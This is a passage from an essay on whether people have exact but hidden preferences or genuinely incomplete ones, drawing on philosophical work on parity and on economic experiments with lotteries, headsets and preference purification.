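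Gert had used a simpler model. According to Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, Gert gave each option a range of permissible strengths of preference. One option is then better than another only if its whole range lies higher. This model can't represent Raz's careers properly. Suppose the range for the lawyer's career ends at 5. A slightly improved legal career is better, so its range starts above 5. If it is still not better than the clarinettist's career, the clarinettist's range must reach above 5 too. The range for a slightly improved career as a clarinettist must then start higher still, which makes that career better than the original legal career. So if slightly improving one career doesn't make it better than the other, slightly improving the other must make that one better. In real cases, it may be that neither improvement does so. Chang (2005), in *Parity,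 interval value, and choice*, also argues that intervals cannot represent parity.

### Having a preference between options on a par

On Rabinowicz's account, a preference is a disposition to choose something for reasons, and not a judgment that it is better. Someone can therefore know that two careers are on a par and still definitely prefer one. Imagine two friends, Anna and Ben, who each have to choose between law and music:

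| | The careers are on a par | The legal career is better |
|---|---|---|
| Anna has an exact preference | She prefers music and would need exactly $43,200 more a year to switch to law | She prefers law, as she should, or prefers music and is making a mistake |
| Ben has a gap | He has no preference, and rationality may permit this | He has no preference, although he should prefer law if he knows the careers well |

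In the first column, another $1,000 a year would not make the legal career *better* than the musical one, yet there is an exact salary at which Anna would switch. The small improvement argument about careers therefore gives no reason to think that Anna's preferences have gaps. Equally, proof that one career is better would show that Ben ought to prefer it, not that he already has a hidden preference for it. Even then, he might not be irrational to have no preference, because Rabinowicz assumes that people are familiar with the options, and someone who isn't may reasonably have none.

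A system that learns preferences therefore faces different problems from one that learns values. Suppose 60 people out of 100 choose music and 40 choose law. A system that learns values should not conclude that music is slightly better or that 40 people are wrong, since the careers may be on a par and all 100 choices reasonable. A system that learns preferences can find out exactly what Anna wants, and would get it wrong only if it mixed her answers with everyone else's. It can't do the same for Ben, because he has no preference to find, even if the facts about value are clear.

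This division is less clear if a person's preference helps to determine what is better for them. Raz described someone choosing between a pear and a banana that are incomparable. He thought that wanting the pear can make choosing it rational but is no reason to judge it better. In *Hard Choices*, Chang objects that this counts the want twice. She argues that if the want matters to the choice, it should have counted when the fruits were first compared, and the pear was better all along. On Raz's view, Anna's preference leaves the careers incomparable. If Chang's objection is right and Anna's preference matters to which career is better for her, the careers were never on a par for her.

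Philosophers also disagree about whether there is a fourth preference relation besides preferring X, preferring Y and being indifferent. Chang thinks there is. Rabinowicz thinks those three are enough, together with the gap where a person has none of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gustafsson replied that Chang's argument about values should work for preferences too, if it works at all.

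The same argument can be applied to the lottery respondent. They clearly have an attitude to the choice between £17 and the lottery, and adding a penny never seems enough to leave them without one. So they would still have an attitude at £25, where they neither prefer one option nor are indifferent, and it would have to be a fourth kind. But this argument also has the form of a sorites. A fourth attitude also wouldn't give the respondent an exact preference, so it would still count as a preference gap. It would mean only that the respondent had compared the options and found them on a par, whereas on Rabinowicz's account people with a gap typically feel conflicted because they can't balance the reasons on each side.

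### Making a reason by committing to an option

If two careers, such as philosophy and law, are on a par, neither the facts nor more careful weighing will show that one is better. Chang thinks a person can then *commit* to one of them instead of tossing a coin. They do this by putting their will behind one of its features, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy. On her view, this creates a new reason to choose philosophy, and the person may now have more reason to be a philosopher than a lawyer. Someone else in the same position could commit to the financial security of law and have more reason to be a lawyer.

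Unlike a promise, a commitment does not need anyone else's acceptance, and the person can withdraw it as soon as they find that their will is no longer behind it. People can create reasons by committing only when the reasons they already have are on a par, so nobody can give themselves a good reason to murder someone this way. Instead of committing, people can also *drift*, which means choosing an option intentionally without putting themselves behind it, as when someone goes to law school because it is the safe choice or will please their parents.

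Chang holds that people can create a reason just by willing it, which may seem strange. She compares committing to stipulating what a word means, where the act itself brings about the result. She also argues that if all our reasons came from outside us, we could only discover them and obey. Even if she is right, people's ability to commit is not evidence for parity in particular. Someone who thinks the careers are incomparable, or that the comparison is vague, could also hold that a commitment gives people a new reason.

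Chang's claim is about reasons, but people who commit to something usually come to prefer it as well. Suppose Ben says at 25 that he can't rank the two careers, and at 27 that he would much rather be a musician. If he committed to music in between, his preference is new. His answer at 27 is good evidence of what he wants now, but it would be wrong to conclude that he had preferred music at 25 without knowing it. Alternatively, he may have realised that he had dreaded the law all along. His answer would be equally firm in both cases, so the firmness of a later answer does not show that the person has uncovered a hidden value. If Ben drifted into music, even his choice of career is weak evidence of a preference, since he may never have come to prefer it.

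## What experiments show about the two readings

Ben's firm answer at 27 could not show whether he had discovered an existing preference or formed a new one. Experimenters can gather more evidence by asking many people the same question twice, paying them to answer carefully and letting them refuse to choose. But a result supports one reading only if it is less likely under the other, and few of these experiments were designed to distinguish the two.

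### The same lottery twice

Cubitt and colleagues analysed the answers of 79 people at the University of Nottingham, who between them filled in tables for 33 lotteries. On average, 87% of people reported an imprecision interval for a given lottery, and at least 61% did so for every lottery. For one of the 33, the lottery that pays £35 or £17, the intervals averaged £3.73 and people switched to the money at £24.76 on average, so the imaginary respondent is fairly typical.

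A sceptic could doubt that these intervals mean much, because ticking "not sure" didn't affect anyone's pay. A participant who knew exactly what the lottery was worth to them might still have reported a little doubt on either side of that value, just to be helpful.

Cubitt and colleagues tested whether the intervals reflected something real. People filled in a second table for some of the lotteries, after other lotteries and about 15 minutes of unrelated tasks. The average interval widened for seven of the 14 repeated lotteries and narrowed for the other seven, with an overall change of about half of 1%. People with wider intervals also moved their switch points further between the two tables. For lotteries with the same features, each extra pound of interval width was associated with about 11p more movement, although intervals and lottery features together explained only about a tenth of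 the variation in movement.

The stable widths of the intervals are evidence against temporary confusion, and against the idea that people form an exact preference as soon as an experimenter makes them choose a cutoff. But the intervals would also be stable if people had an exact value obscured by a constant amount of noise, or if their preferences had a lasting gap. Either could also explain why switch points moved more when the interval was wider. The sessions lasted about 90 minutes, which may be too short for people to discover a value they had never known.

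### Letting people withhold a comparison

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) gave people a reason to be careful about saying they didn't know how they ranked two gambles. Over 1,300 people took part online, 639 of them in the main experiment. Each gamble paid one sum if a dictionary's "word of the day" three days later was a verb and another if it wasn't. For each pair, people could rank the first gamble higher, the second higher, or both exactly the same, or they could say they didn't know.

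The researchers told participants that an algorithm would learn from these rankings which gambles they liked, then choose for them between two gambles they had not compared. Their payment might depend on its choice. The algorithm ignored every "don't know", so participants could give that answer to keep a doubtful comparison from affecting their payment.

In the main experiment, 39% of people withheld at least one comparison, but "don't know" made up only about 3% of all answers. By contrast, an interval of £3.73 covers more than a fifth of the rows in the table for the £35 lottery. People may admit doubt more readily when it costs them nothing, or a table of closely spaced sums may encourage them to.

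Participants in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment did not seem to use "don't know" to mean "equal". When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two equal and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. The pairs that participants declined to rank also tended to differ more in their payoffs than the pairs they ranked equal.

Some people might have withheld comparisons because they didn't know how likely a verb was. Of the 47% who said they were unsure of their estimate, 43% withheld a comparison, compared with 36% of those who were sure. Nielsen and Rigotti then ran the experiment with about 300 new people and told them the exact probability, which was one third or one half. The proportion who withheld a comparison barely changed, at 37%, so ignorance of the odds explains little of the imprecision.

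Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of it comes from "imprecise tastes". In the model they use, a person has a set *U* of utility functions instead of a single one, and ranks gamble *p* at least as high as gamble *q* if and only if

E[*u*(*p*)] ≥ E[*u*(*q*)] for every *u* in *U*,

where E[*u*(*p*)] is the average utility of *p* according to *u*. If the functions disagree, the person doesn't rank the pair. Most of the answers fitted this model, but Levi's distinction applies to it, since the set could list hypotheses about one true function or functions that the person's tastes all admit. Either way, the model says that people will withhold the same comparisons.

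In a further test with 200 people, the researchers hid some of the payments or replaced them with complicated sums, and the proportion who withheld at least one comparison rose to 76%. In one pair, both gambles paid $14 if the word was not a verb. If it was a verb, one paid *x* dollars and the other *y*, and participants did not know either amount. Here 36% said they didn't know how they ranked the gambles. The researchers had set *x* at 2 and *y* at 5, so anyone who wanted more money would have preferred the second gamble if they had seen the amounts. "Don't know" therefore expressed ignorance here. The rise to 76% shows that people use this answer when they lack facts, but it does not show what they meant by it when they had all the facts.

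### Clear preferences that people reversed

Participants in the main experiment also answered the same questions in a version that made them choose one gamble. When they had stated a clear preference in the first version, they chose the other gamble 14% of the time in the second, and 95% of them did this at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals come from gaps in people's preferences that they don't know they have. On that view, 98% of the participants had incomplete preferences.

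The 95% is less striking than it looks because each person stated about 45 clear preferences. Someone who had an exact preference in every case but chose wrongly 6% of the time would still have a 94% chance of at least one reversal.

People tended to reverse their choices on the same comparisons for which others withheld a preference, with correlations of about 0.8. This suggests that some comparisons are hard for nearly everyone. But they could be hard because many people have no preference between the two gambles, or because many people value the two almost equally, and so hesitate and make mistakes.

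Forced choices also violated transitivity more often, at about 4.0%, compared with 1.7% for the clear preferences people stated when they could withhold an answer. Again, both readings predict this. People who have to answer when they are unsure will sometimes misjudge their true value if they have one, and will sometimes choose inconsistently if they don't.

### Paying to choose

Someone who has no preference between two options has no reason to pay to choose between them. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, used this idea in an experiment with 175 students in China. The students considered a safer bet, with a 70% chance of ¥24, and a riskier bet, with a 25% chance of ¥80. They compared each bet with a series of alternatives, such as sums of money. Each time, they could pay ¥0.10 to take the bet, pay ¥0.10 to take the alternative, or let a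 computer pick one at random for free.

During the experiment, 77.7% of the students let the computer pick at least once. The range of sums over which they did so averaged ¥4.74 for the riskier bet.

That range is too wide for a simple version of the ignorance reading. Suppose a student doesn't know exactly what the riskier bet is worth to them, but their best estimate is ¥15. If the alternative is ¥16, taking it is ¥0.50 better on average than letting the computer pick, so it is worth paying ¥0.10 to choose it. The student should use the computer only when the sum is within ¥0.20 of their estimate, which is a range of ¥0.40, but the actual range was more than ten times as wide.

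People with hidden values might still have used the computer to hedge against choosing wrongly, or because they disliked paying or enjoyed leaving the choice to chance. Shi and colleagues found that students who cared less about being in control had wider ranges, which suggests that the ranges did not measure preference alone.

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl addressed the last of these possibilities in an earlier experiment. Their *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) reports that about half of the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) recounts a follow-up in which half of the people who had repeatedly left the choice to a random device were never willing to pay a small amount to do so, while about a third always were. That third may have been attracted to the randomness itself.

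The students' choices did not fit a simple gap either. If the range were a gap, students who had to put a single value on a bet should have chosen one inside it, but 28% gave at least one value outside it. Students whose ranges for the two bets did not overlap should have chosen the same bet every time. But when Shi and colleagues offered the choice nine times, 60 of these 119 students varied their answers.

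Nearly half of the students (47.5%) chose one bet over the other but did not put a higher value on the one they chose. Most of these students chose the safer bet and put at least as high a value on the riskier one. Shi and colleagues simulated the experiment with models in which the same kind of randomness affects choices and valuations. One group of models assumed incomplete preferences, and another assumed that people hedge because they are uncertain of their true preferences. None of these models produced such reversals in more than 26% of students on average. The researchers concluded that how they asked the question affected the students' answers. Students might still have a hidden true value for each bet if one of the two procedures is biased, but someone would have to show which one.

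### Paying to wait

Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied real goods instead of gambles. They showed people sets of two to five headsets that cost about the same but had different features. One group had to choose a headset from every set, while the other could postpone the choice. Anyone who postponed and later won a headset lost £1 of their payment, or 50p in a second experiment.

Of the people who could postpone their choice, 35% did so at least once. In the first experiment, people could try the headsets before making a final choice, but in the second they learned nothing new by waiting. People postponed about as often in both, so they do not seem to have done it to get more facts about the headsets. They may have hoped to find out which headset they already preferred, or they may have had no preference and wanted to put off picking.

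Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that postponing a choice is not enough to show that someone's preferences are incomplete. In the first experiment, 58 people postponed even when there was only one headset and so nothing to compare. The researchers left these people out of the main analysis.

Of the people who could postpone, 71% never contradicted themselves in the choices they made, compared with 57% of those who had to choose every time. The difference came from people who scored as indecisive on a personality questionnaire. In the most indecisive third, 78% were fully consistent if they could postpone but only 47% if they could not. In the most decisive third, the figures were 72% and 70%. Letting people postpone apparently removed many choices that would have been misleading evidence of what they wanted.

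For more than 80% of those who postponed, the best-fitting model was one in which a person has incomplete preferences and postpones unless they prefer one option to all the others. But a person would make exactly the same choices if they had a complete ranking, knew only part of it, and postponed unless they knew which option was best.

Among the people who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new set. Costa-Gomes and colleagues call this learning through introspection. But these people could equally have been forming their preferences gradually, since someone who had just decided that sound quality mattered most would also become more consistent.

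### Doubt about one's best decision

The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber study cognitive uncertainty, which they define in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (2026) as people's uncertainty about which decision is best for them in advance, given whatever preferences they have. After someone chooses between a lottery and a sure payment, the experimenter asks how certain they are, as a percentage, that they made their best decision.

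People who report more of this uncertainty tend to respond less to changes in the features of a problem, such as the size of a prize. Enke and Graeber point out that we would expect this of people with imperfect information about their best decision. The pattern fits the ignorance reading well, but a gap in preferences could have a similar effect. Someone who has no preference between the lottery and any sum from £23.50 to £26.50 may respond very little when the offer rises from £24 to £26.

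The question also presupposes that there is a best decision. A person with a gap in their preferences might answer "50%" because the scale has no option for saying that neither choice is best.

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, investigated what people mean when they report low confidence. They asked participants to rate possible reasons for their doubt, and some of these reasons fit one reading better than the other:

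| Reason for doubt | Reading it fits best |
|---|---|
| The person may have misapplied their own criterion | Ignorance |
| They see several right ways to think about their aims | Indeterminacy |
| They find the options almost equally good | Either |
| They haven't thought carefully about their aims | Either |
| They can't be sure what the lottery will pay | Neither |

The last reason received the highest ratings. Bernheim and colleagues concluded that people often report low confidence because their choice might turn out badly, not because they think they could have chosen better.

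Enke and Graeber repeated the exercise with 206 people and added a question. The unpredictable payout was again the most important reason in 49% of the cases where people reported any doubt. But in 74% of those cases, people said they meant that it made them unsure which decision was best for them. This is plausible, because lotteries with more widely spread outcomes seem harder to choose between. In data on 948 choices between a lottery and a sure payment, people faced each choice five times in a row and contradicted themselves more often when the lottery's possible payouts were further apart.

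So most of these people probably did doubt their decision, but they could have felt that doubt whether or not they had an exact preference. Enke and Graeber note that the list of reasons left out what may be the most natural one, that it is hard to work out which option you prefer. An experimenter could add that reason and also "I don't think I prefer either". The answers would at least show which reading people accept about themselves, although people could be wrong about this.

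### Lotteries with the risk removed

Nobody else can tell the lottery respondent that £24 is the wrong value, because the respondent may simply dislike risk. In *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) devised tasks that do have a right answer. He paired lotteries with riskless "mirrors", which pay the lottery's average payout for certain. The mirror of the £35 lottery would pay 60% of £35 plus 40% of £17, which is £27.80. If you want as much money as possible, you prefer this mirror to £25, even if you haven't done the sum and don't realise it.

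Oprea found that people misvalued mirrors much as they value lotteries. They typically value a small chance of a large prize at more than its average payout, and a large chance at less. With mirrors, they overvalued small percentages of a prize and undervalued large ones, to roughly the same degree. Oprea also reports that the people who did this most with mirrors tended to do it most with lotteries.

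This is the best experimental evidence for the ignorance reading, because people certainly had an exact preference about the mirrors and many acted against it. It also suggests an explanation for the £3.80 gap between the lottery respondent's switch point and the average payout. If that respondent also switched at £24 for the mirror, the whole gap could come from difficulty combining percentages and sums, and they might not dislike risk at all.

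In *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, Daniel Banki and three colleagues re-analysed the data and argued that the match between lotteries and mirrors came from the 75% of participants who had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. These participants also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Among the other 25%, the pattern seemed to disappear from the median valuations of mirrors. Oprea (2025) answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that it remained in the averages. Both can be true if most of the careful participants valued the mirrors correctly and a minority were far out in the same direction, which would move the average but not the median.

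Bernheim and colleagues tried to keep people from mistaking riskless tasks for similar lotteries by stressing that the tasks involved no risk and checking who had understood this. Among people who were not confused, two well-known patterns in lottery choices became much weaker in the riskless tasks but remained strong in the risky ones. One was a reluctance to take even small risks. Difficulty with the arithmetic therefore probably explains only part of how people value lotteries.

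Even if Oprea's original result held in full, it would not show that the lottery has an exact hidden value. The mirror is worth £27.80 to anyone who wants more money, but people can value it without weighing any risk.

### What result could separate the readings

One useful experiment would combine mirrors with a "not sure" column. If a respondent were unsure about seven sums for both the lottery and its mirror, trouble with the arithmetic could explain all their doubt. If, after a few minutes with a calculator, they became sure about every sum for the mirror but were still unsure about seven for the lottery, their remaining doubt would be about how much the risk matters to them. The experiment still wouldn't show whether they have an exact attitude to risk that they can't see or no exact attitude.

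Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer designed an experiment in 2006 that comes close to testing the small improvement argument with real money. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe it, people could commit to a slightly improved lottery, commit to a slightly improved sum of money, or keep the two original options open for a week. Someone who knew they were exactly indifferent between the originals would take one of the improvements, so the researchers interpreted passing up both as a sign of incomplete preferences. But a person who expected to discover their hidden value during the week would have just as good a reason to wait.

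A more promising approach is to test whether people who start thinking about the lottery in different ways reach the same value. One person can't consider it for the first time twice, but an experimenter can divide a large group at random. One half could begin with the chance of £35 and the other with the risk of being left with £17, and both could continue until everyone settled on a firm value. Suppose the averages were £25.60 and £24.40. In large random groups, any hidden values should have almost the same average, so the order of thinking must have moved at least one group's answers away from them.

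Each half would then work through what the other half had considered first. If people have hidden values and are correcting their mistakes, the two averages should converge. If the averages stayed £1.20 apart and people could find no mistake in their reasoning, the order in which they considered things would seem to have helped create their values.

Neither outcome would be conclusive. People's answers might continue to differ because they were attached to their first answers, or converge because they had all formed new preferences from the same considerations. The experimenter could make the first explanation less likely by waiting until people had forgotten their first answers. The second would be harder to rule out, though it would be less plausible if answers converged from many different starting points.

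An epistemicist could accept any of these results and still believe there is a true value that nobody can know. Experiments can test the more ordinary claim that something about the person fixes a value, and that careful thought brings them closer to it.

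## Whether rationality supplies the missing exact preference

Many economists think that rational people have complete and consistent preferences. If so, the respondent ought to have an exact value for the lottery, even if they don't have one now. An analyst might then be able to work out what that value should be and treat it as the respondent's own.

### Treating inconsistent choices as mistakes

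Economists traditionally judge how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer, and infer those preferences from their choices. The inference is difficult when choices depend on things that don't seem to matter. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

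Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) use this example in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* to introduce a common response, which they call preference purification. Economists who follow it treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control.

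This is sometimes easy. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer signs up for the more expensive tariff because the price list is confusing, we can safely assume the customer would rather pay less. But nothing similar shows whether $7.12 is too much for the mug or $3.12 too little.

In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a method for harder cases, such as a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers were inconsistent:

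1. The doctor fits a psychological model to the answers. In this model, people give some probabilities more or less weight than they should and care more about losses than about equal gains.
2. The doctor replaces these distortions with the neutral values implied by expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.
3. The doctor chooses the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest.

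Infante and colleagues doubt that the distortions are errors, because the model describes the patient's choices, not the reasoning behind them. The distortions would be errors if the patient had been trying to apply expected utility theory and had got the probabilities wrong, but someone who has just read that a risk is 1% knows that it is 1%.

### The inner rational agent

According to Infante and colleagues, economists who purify preferences treat each person as having an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Infante and colleagues know of no psychological theory that explains how such an agent would form its preferences.

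They illustrate the problem with Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing all published information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may still not settle which is better for him. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently, as Joe does.

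If a rational person must have a preference here, SuperReasoner would have to construct one, arbitrarily if necessary, and we would learn nothing about Joe's preference from this new one.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who coined the term "preference purification", defended some uses of the practice. In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questioned the charge that purified preferences have no psychological basis. He thinks that if Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can infer, without imagining an agent inside him, that he really prefers fruit.

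In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply that Joe may also care about small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria to buy cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is.

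Hausman's inference would be reasonable if Joe regretted the cake almost everywhere, including in the cafeteria. So purification doesn't always require an inner agent. But an economist who wants an exact measure of welfare needs a preference for every pair of options, even when the person's regrets about them conflict.

Thoma (2026) notes in *The precision fallacy* that Lukas Beck has appealed instead to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, however they were formed. On this approach, Joe's purified preferences are those of a coherent version of Joe who is otherwise as similar to him as possible. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this means choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake. He could become coherent by giving up only his intention to choose cake, or by giving up only his intention to stay healthy.

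Beck suggests breaking such ties with other evidence about welfare, such as the fact that good health usually benefits people. This makes sense if, as Hausman holds, a person's preferences are only evidence of what is good for them. But it gives us a reason to think fruit would be better for Joe, not that he already preferred it. And we couldn't use common knowledge about human welfare to determine whether the lottery is worth £24.20 or £25.20 to the respondent.

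### The precision fallacy

Johanna Thoma's own objection to purification would apply even if economists could measure people's attitudes perfectly. She grants that expected utility theory is correct in requiring people to have complete and transitive preferences, rank risky options by their average utility, and not change their preferences with irrelevant features of the context. She therefore grants that people with "fuzzy" (vague or indeterminate) attitudes ought to make their preferences precise. The *precision fallacy* is to conclude from this that we can already measure their welfare precisely.

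By "welfare" Thoma means what people want or judge desirable for themselves. Her point depends on the difference between two claims:

- Rationality requires the respondent to have some exact value for the lottery.
- There is some exact value that rationality requires the respondent to have.

A club can require every member to choose a locker without requiring any member to choose a particular one. Similarly, rationality could require a person to have an exact value without requiring that value to be £24.37.

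The mathematics of expected utility shows how much it leaves open. Let *u* be the respondent's utility for money, and set *u*(£17) = 0 and *u*(£35) = 1. The lottery's expected utility is then

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6,

so its exact value is the sum *x* for which *u*(*x*) = 0.6. But the theory allows any *u* that rises with money, so *x* could be anywhere between £17 and £35. The respondent's clear preferences narrow this to somewhere between £23 and £27. Their answers about other lotteries might narrow it further, but if those answers are imprecise too, they may still leave a range.

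### Tasteful flats

Thoma describes three ways a person's attitudes can fail to settle the matter, one of which is that a desire can be vague. Suppose someone wants a tasteful flat and is choosing among flats that are otherwise equally good. A landlord replaces a flat's forty ornate gold fittings with plain ones, one at a time. The original flat is clearly tacky and the final one clearly tasteful, but no single replacement seems to make the difference. The person is therefore indifferent between the flat before and after each replacement, yet prefers the final flat to the original.

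These preferences aren't transitive. To satisfy expected utility theory, the person must at some step prefer the flat with one fewer gold fitting. Suppose the flat is clearly tacky until the landlord has replaced 15 fittings and clearly tasteful once they have replaced 25. The preference could then begin at any replacement from the 16th to the 25th, and neither the theory nor the desire for a tasteful flat determines which one.

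The person could replace the desire for a tasteful flat with a desire for one that meets some exact standard, or keep the vague desire and settle on an arbitrary cutoff for choosing. In the second case, Thoma points out, one could argue that their welfare remains indeterminate even after their preferences have become exact.

An epistemicist would say that the desire does fix a cutoff, because "tasteful" has an exact boundary, but an economist still couldn't calculate it.

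### Size against commute

Even if each desire is exact, a person may not have settled how much weight to give it. Thoma imagines someone choosing among three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

If they compare two flats at a time and choose the one that is better in more respects, they will prefer D to C, E to D, and C to E. Expected utility theory rules out this cycle, but reversing any one of the three preferences would break it. The resulting rankings are E, D, C; D, C, E; and C, E, D. All three are equally close to the person's actual preferences, so no single coherent version of this person is the most similar.

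Their other attitudes might break the tie. If they clearly care most about a short commute, for example, the ranking should be D, C, E. But they may have no settled view about how much extra space would make up for a longer journey.

Calling the person exactly indifferent between C and D wouldn't solve the problem. As in the small improvement argument, a slightly larger version of D might still not seem better than C.

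### Two ways to repair the Allais choices

A person's attitude to risk can also be unsettled. Thoma uses a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, with the prizes adjusted for inflation. One of 100 tickets determines the prize:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €250 million | €1.25 billion | Nothing |
| B | €250 million | €250 million | €250 million |
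| C | Nothing | €1.25 billion | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | €250 million | €250 million |

Offered A or B, many people choose B, which makes them rich for certain. Offered C or D, they often choose C. But tickets 1–89 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so only the last eleven tickets should matter. In expected utility theory, B's advantage over A is

0.11*u*(€250 million) − 0.10*u*(€1.25 billion) − 0.01*u*(€0),

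and this is also D's advantage over C. Someone who prefers B should therefore prefer D.

A person who has chosen B and C can become consistent either by switching from C to D, the more cautious change, or by switching from B to A, the bolder one. Thoma hypothesizes that there is often no psychological fact about which change better reflects the person's attitude to risk.

The theory requires people to maximise average utility, not average money, so it does not favour A and C just because they pay more on average. Even someone who wants every extra euro equally can follow the theory and choose B and D, because they may dislike risk itself.

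Leonard Savage, who developed his own axioms for expected utility theory, gave the inconsistent answers when he first saw the puzzle. As Infante and colleagues recount, he then asked himself whether he would exchange a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he kept his cautious answer, reversed the other and concluded that he had "corrected an error". But he relied on this third choice because he felt more confident about it. Someone who felt most confident about choosing C could just as consistently have reversed the cautious answer instead.

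### Correcting people who made no mistake

Thoma thinks false precision can lead policymakers to interfere when nobody has acted against their own interests. Suppose that on Monday someone prefers a small, tasteful flat near work, and on Tuesday they prefer a large, tacky one near the countryside. If their attitudes don't settle which is better for them, and they lose nothing by changing their mind, neither choice was a mistake. Yet an economist might identify one flat as their true preference and recommend steering them towards it.

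Thoma accepts that someone who keeps switching is irrational if expected utility theory is correct. But behavioural interventions usually target particular choices, such as buying sweets at a checkout, rather than helping people become more consistent. They also interfere with people's autonomy, at least slightly, and that interference is hard to justify if they correct nothing.

The analyst's own values may also decide which exact preference a person is supposed to have. Thoma notes that writers on "nudges", small changes in how options are presented, tend to assume that shoppers really want the healthier food. She also argues that methods like the one for the unconscious patient impose a neutral attitude to risk. These two examples don't show how often this happens, but the lottery shows how much difference it could make. If an analyst assumed that the respondent valued every extra pound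 equally and should be neutral about risk, the analyst would value the lottery at its average payout of £27.80. But the respondent is sure that they prefer £27 to the lottery, so the analyst would be overruling a clear preference rather than filling in a missing one.

### Leaving some options unranked

One of Thoma's remedies is to use a measure of welfare that can leave some options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel developed one based on choices alone in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; final version 2009). On their measure, *x* is "unambiguously chosen over" *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the other options and circumstances, such as the time of day or the way the options are presented. If the person sometimes chooses *x* and sometimes *y*, the two may remain unranked.

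Suppose the person who preferred D to C, E to D and C to E would take E if all three flats were available. They never take C when they could have D, or D when they could have E, so their preferences for D over C and E over D stand. But they choose C over E when those are the only two options, and E over C when D is also available. C and E are therefore unranked, and the person's preferences no longer form a cycle.

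Unambiguous choices cannot form a circle, provided that the person would choose something from any set of options. If the first of three flats were unambiguously chosen over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, the person could never take any of them when all three were available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other measure ranks more pairs of options without sometimes overruling what a person chooses.

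Economists can still use the measure to recommend policies. Thoma reports that Bernheim and two colleagues used it to assess the default options in pension plans. She admits that most economists aren't familiar with it.

However, Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not distinguish fuzzy attitudes from random mistakes. Suppose someone has a hidden value of £24.37 for the lottery but mistakenly accepts £23 instead about one time in eleven. The rule would leave the lottery and £23 unranked, although the person prefers the lottery. Analysts can discard choices that people made when they were confused or misinformed, but they may be unable to identify random slips, so an unranked pair does not prove that the person lacks a preference between the two options.

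Thoma's other remedy is to keep the exact measure and admit that it no longer reflects only what people want. A government could decide, for instance, to favour health wherever people's own attitudes leave the choice open. This need not go against anyone's interests as they see them, but Thoma thinks such a decision should be deliberate, transparent and subject to democratic control.

Infante and colleagues recommend a similar modesty, which they call "regularisation". An economist's model of unemployment might give every job seeker one home. Assigning people who have two homes to one of them may be useful, but it doesn't reveal where they really live. An economist could treat an exact preference the same way, as a simplification that the model needs.

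### Would reflection lead to one answer?

A defender of exact preferences could drop expected utility theory and appeal instead to what the respondent would prefer after ideal reflection. Some philosophers similarly hold that what is valuable for you is whatever you would value in ideal conditions. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues against relying on this view. Carlsmith thinks you can't always aim to approximate the person you would become in ideal conditions, and must also actively create yourself.

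One difficulty is that people may reach different conclusions depending on what they learn or experience first. Another is deciding which changes count as improvements. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who read it would come to think it had enlightened them, while their present self might call it brainwashing. Someone has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel.

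A person's present attitudes may not settle which process of reflection is ideal, because they may conflict about how to reflect as well as about what to want. Appealing to the person's idealised attitudes would be circular, because we need to know which process is ideal before we know what those attitudes are. The person's approval after the process isn't enough either, since successful brainwashing could also produce it.

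The lottery respondent already has the facts, so they would mainly reflect on how much the risk should matter to them. They could do this by remembering past disappointments, imagining a long series of similar bets or asking what they would advise a friend. Each method might lead to a different value, but the methods might still lead to many of the same preferences. Every sensible method would probably leave the respondent preferring the lottery to £20, and perhaps to £23.50 as well.

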